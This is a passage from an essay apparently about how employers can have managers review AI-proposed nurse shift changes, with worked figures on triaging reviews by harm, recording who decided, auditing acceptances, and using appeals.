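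Training is cheap, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute described an AI's error rate to people either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Stressing the risk protected people better from biased advice. A trainer should therefore tell planners that one suggestion in 20 is wrong, rather than that the software is 95 per cent accurate.

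General training in how judgement goes wrong is less reliable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that such training reduced mental health professionals' errors in written test cases. But training medical students to use cognitive forcing strategies didn't reduce their errors in computer-based cases. An employer shouldn't count on training to make up for a planner's lack of time.

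### Forty changes in one hour

Suppose a ward manager with 22 nurses has one hour to review 40 proposed changes. That leaves 90 seconds for each, more than three times as long as participants in the nurse-scheduling trial spent. In that time, the manager can look at the shift and perhaps at the nurse's previous week, but doesn't have time to phone the nurse.

Suppose the tool sorts the changes by how much harm a mistake could do to staff or patients. Serious changes affect nights, weekends, requests the ward has already granted, or the last certified nurse on a shift. Moderate ones alter someone's working day with plenty of notice. Minor ones include swaps that both nurses have asked for.

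| Group | Changes | Number reviewed | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 6 | 6 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Moderate | 14 | 14 | 90 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Minor | 20 | 6, chosen at random | 90 seconds | 9 minutes |

The manager can now check a nurse's last three months and phone her before moving her to a Saturday night shift. The trade-off is that 14 minor changes take effect without the manager reading them.

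Suppose that in every group one change in ten is wrong, and that a 90-second check catches half of the errors and a five-minute check nine-tenths. Equal checks would catch 2 of the 4 expected errors, while sorted checks would catch only about 1.5. But if the people affected lose eight hours to each uncaught serious error, one hour to a moderate one and five minutes to a minor one, sorting the checks cuts the expected loss from about 3.2 hours to 1.3.

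Whoever sets the sorting rule is responsible for what goes through unread. The rule should use plain facts, such as whether a change affects a night shift, instead of the program's score, because a wrong score could put a harmful change in the minor group. The random checks help find changes that the rule has put in the wrong group. If 15 of the 40 changes are serious, checking those alone takes 75 minutes, and the employer has to provide more time or make fewer changes.

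### Records and audits

A record made at the time can show afterwards who decided what. For the Monday review, it might include these entries:

| Change | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Move Nina to Saturday night | The manager checked her last three months and refused, because it would be her third weekend in a row | Ward manager |
| Let Omar work a sixth day | The manager asked for an exception, and Omar agreed by phone | Senior nurse |
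| Swap two early shifts | The software applied it unread, because both nurses had asked for it | Head office, which set the sorting rule |
| Move Lena's Wednesday shift | The manager accepted it after a 90-second check | Ward manager |

If all four entries read only "approved by ward manager", nobody could tell from the record that there were three different decision-makers. The record should also include the software version, the weights in use, the alternatives shown and the time the planner spent. Time is weak evidence, because a manager may open a proposal and then answer the phone. It could also become another way to monitor managers, so the employer should limit who sees it and what they may use it for.

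Rollwagen and colleagues recommend making it easy for planners to explain why they accepted or rejected a suggestion. To avoid favouring acceptance, an employer could ask planners for a one-sentence reason whether they accept or reject a change, for every serious change and a random tenth of the others.

Audits should likewise cover both overrides and acceptances. An auditor who looks only at overrides will miss managers who accepted bad advice. One fair test is to have a second planner judge a sample of accepted and rejected proposals without knowing what the first planner decided. If one accepted change in ten was wrong, a sample of 29 accepted changes has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If only one in 50 was wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 149.

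An employer can also measure over-reliance by planting a few errors among the AI's proposals, counting how many the planner accepts, and removing all the errors before the rota goes out. The employer should tell planners that it does this, because they may otherwise feel tricked, and because knowing about the planted errors gives them another reason to keep checking.

### When the measures use up the savings

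An employer may object that these measures use up the time the software saves. As a rough estimate, they would take about 17 of the 26 hours that the Taiwanese hospital saved on each monthly schedule, leaving nine. An hour of review each week takes about four hours a month, and an audit might take two. Making one rota in six by hand, to keep the planner's skills, adds about four hours a month on average. Talking to 22 nurses about two entries each takes another seven, although managers were probably having some of these conversations before they had the software.

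The objection is therefore partly right. An employer that counts all 26 hours as savings has left its managers no time for this work. A smaller saving can still be worthwhile, especially if the rotas are fairer. But if the employer won't pay for a proper review, it should consider dropping the review instead of keeping a weak one.

A manager who approves 500 entries in ten minutes has just over a second for each and will catch almost no errors. The approval can also hurt a nurse who complains, because the manager has already signed the rota and may feel obliged to defend it. If the software publishes the rota and the employer says so openly, the first person to consider her complaint will not have to defend an earlier decision of their own.

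Full automation with appeals works best for small decisions, such as break times and swaps between willing colleagues, where the employee can tell that something is wrong and the employer can correct it before the decision takes effect. Each employee should get a specific reason for the decision and, if they appeal, an answer before the shift starts from someone who can change the result. The employer must also give that person enough time to consider each appeal, or appeals will be as weak a check as the review they replaced.

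Appeals won't catch every error. Few nurses will complain that they have too few night shifts, and patients can't object to a thinly staffed night. New and agency staff may be afraid to complain. Automation therefore needs hard limits on staffing and rest, and someone has to check every few months who is getting the unpopular shifts. Decisions that cut someone's pay or put patients at risk should stay with a person who has time to make them. The ward can give that person some of the time it saves by automating shift swaps.
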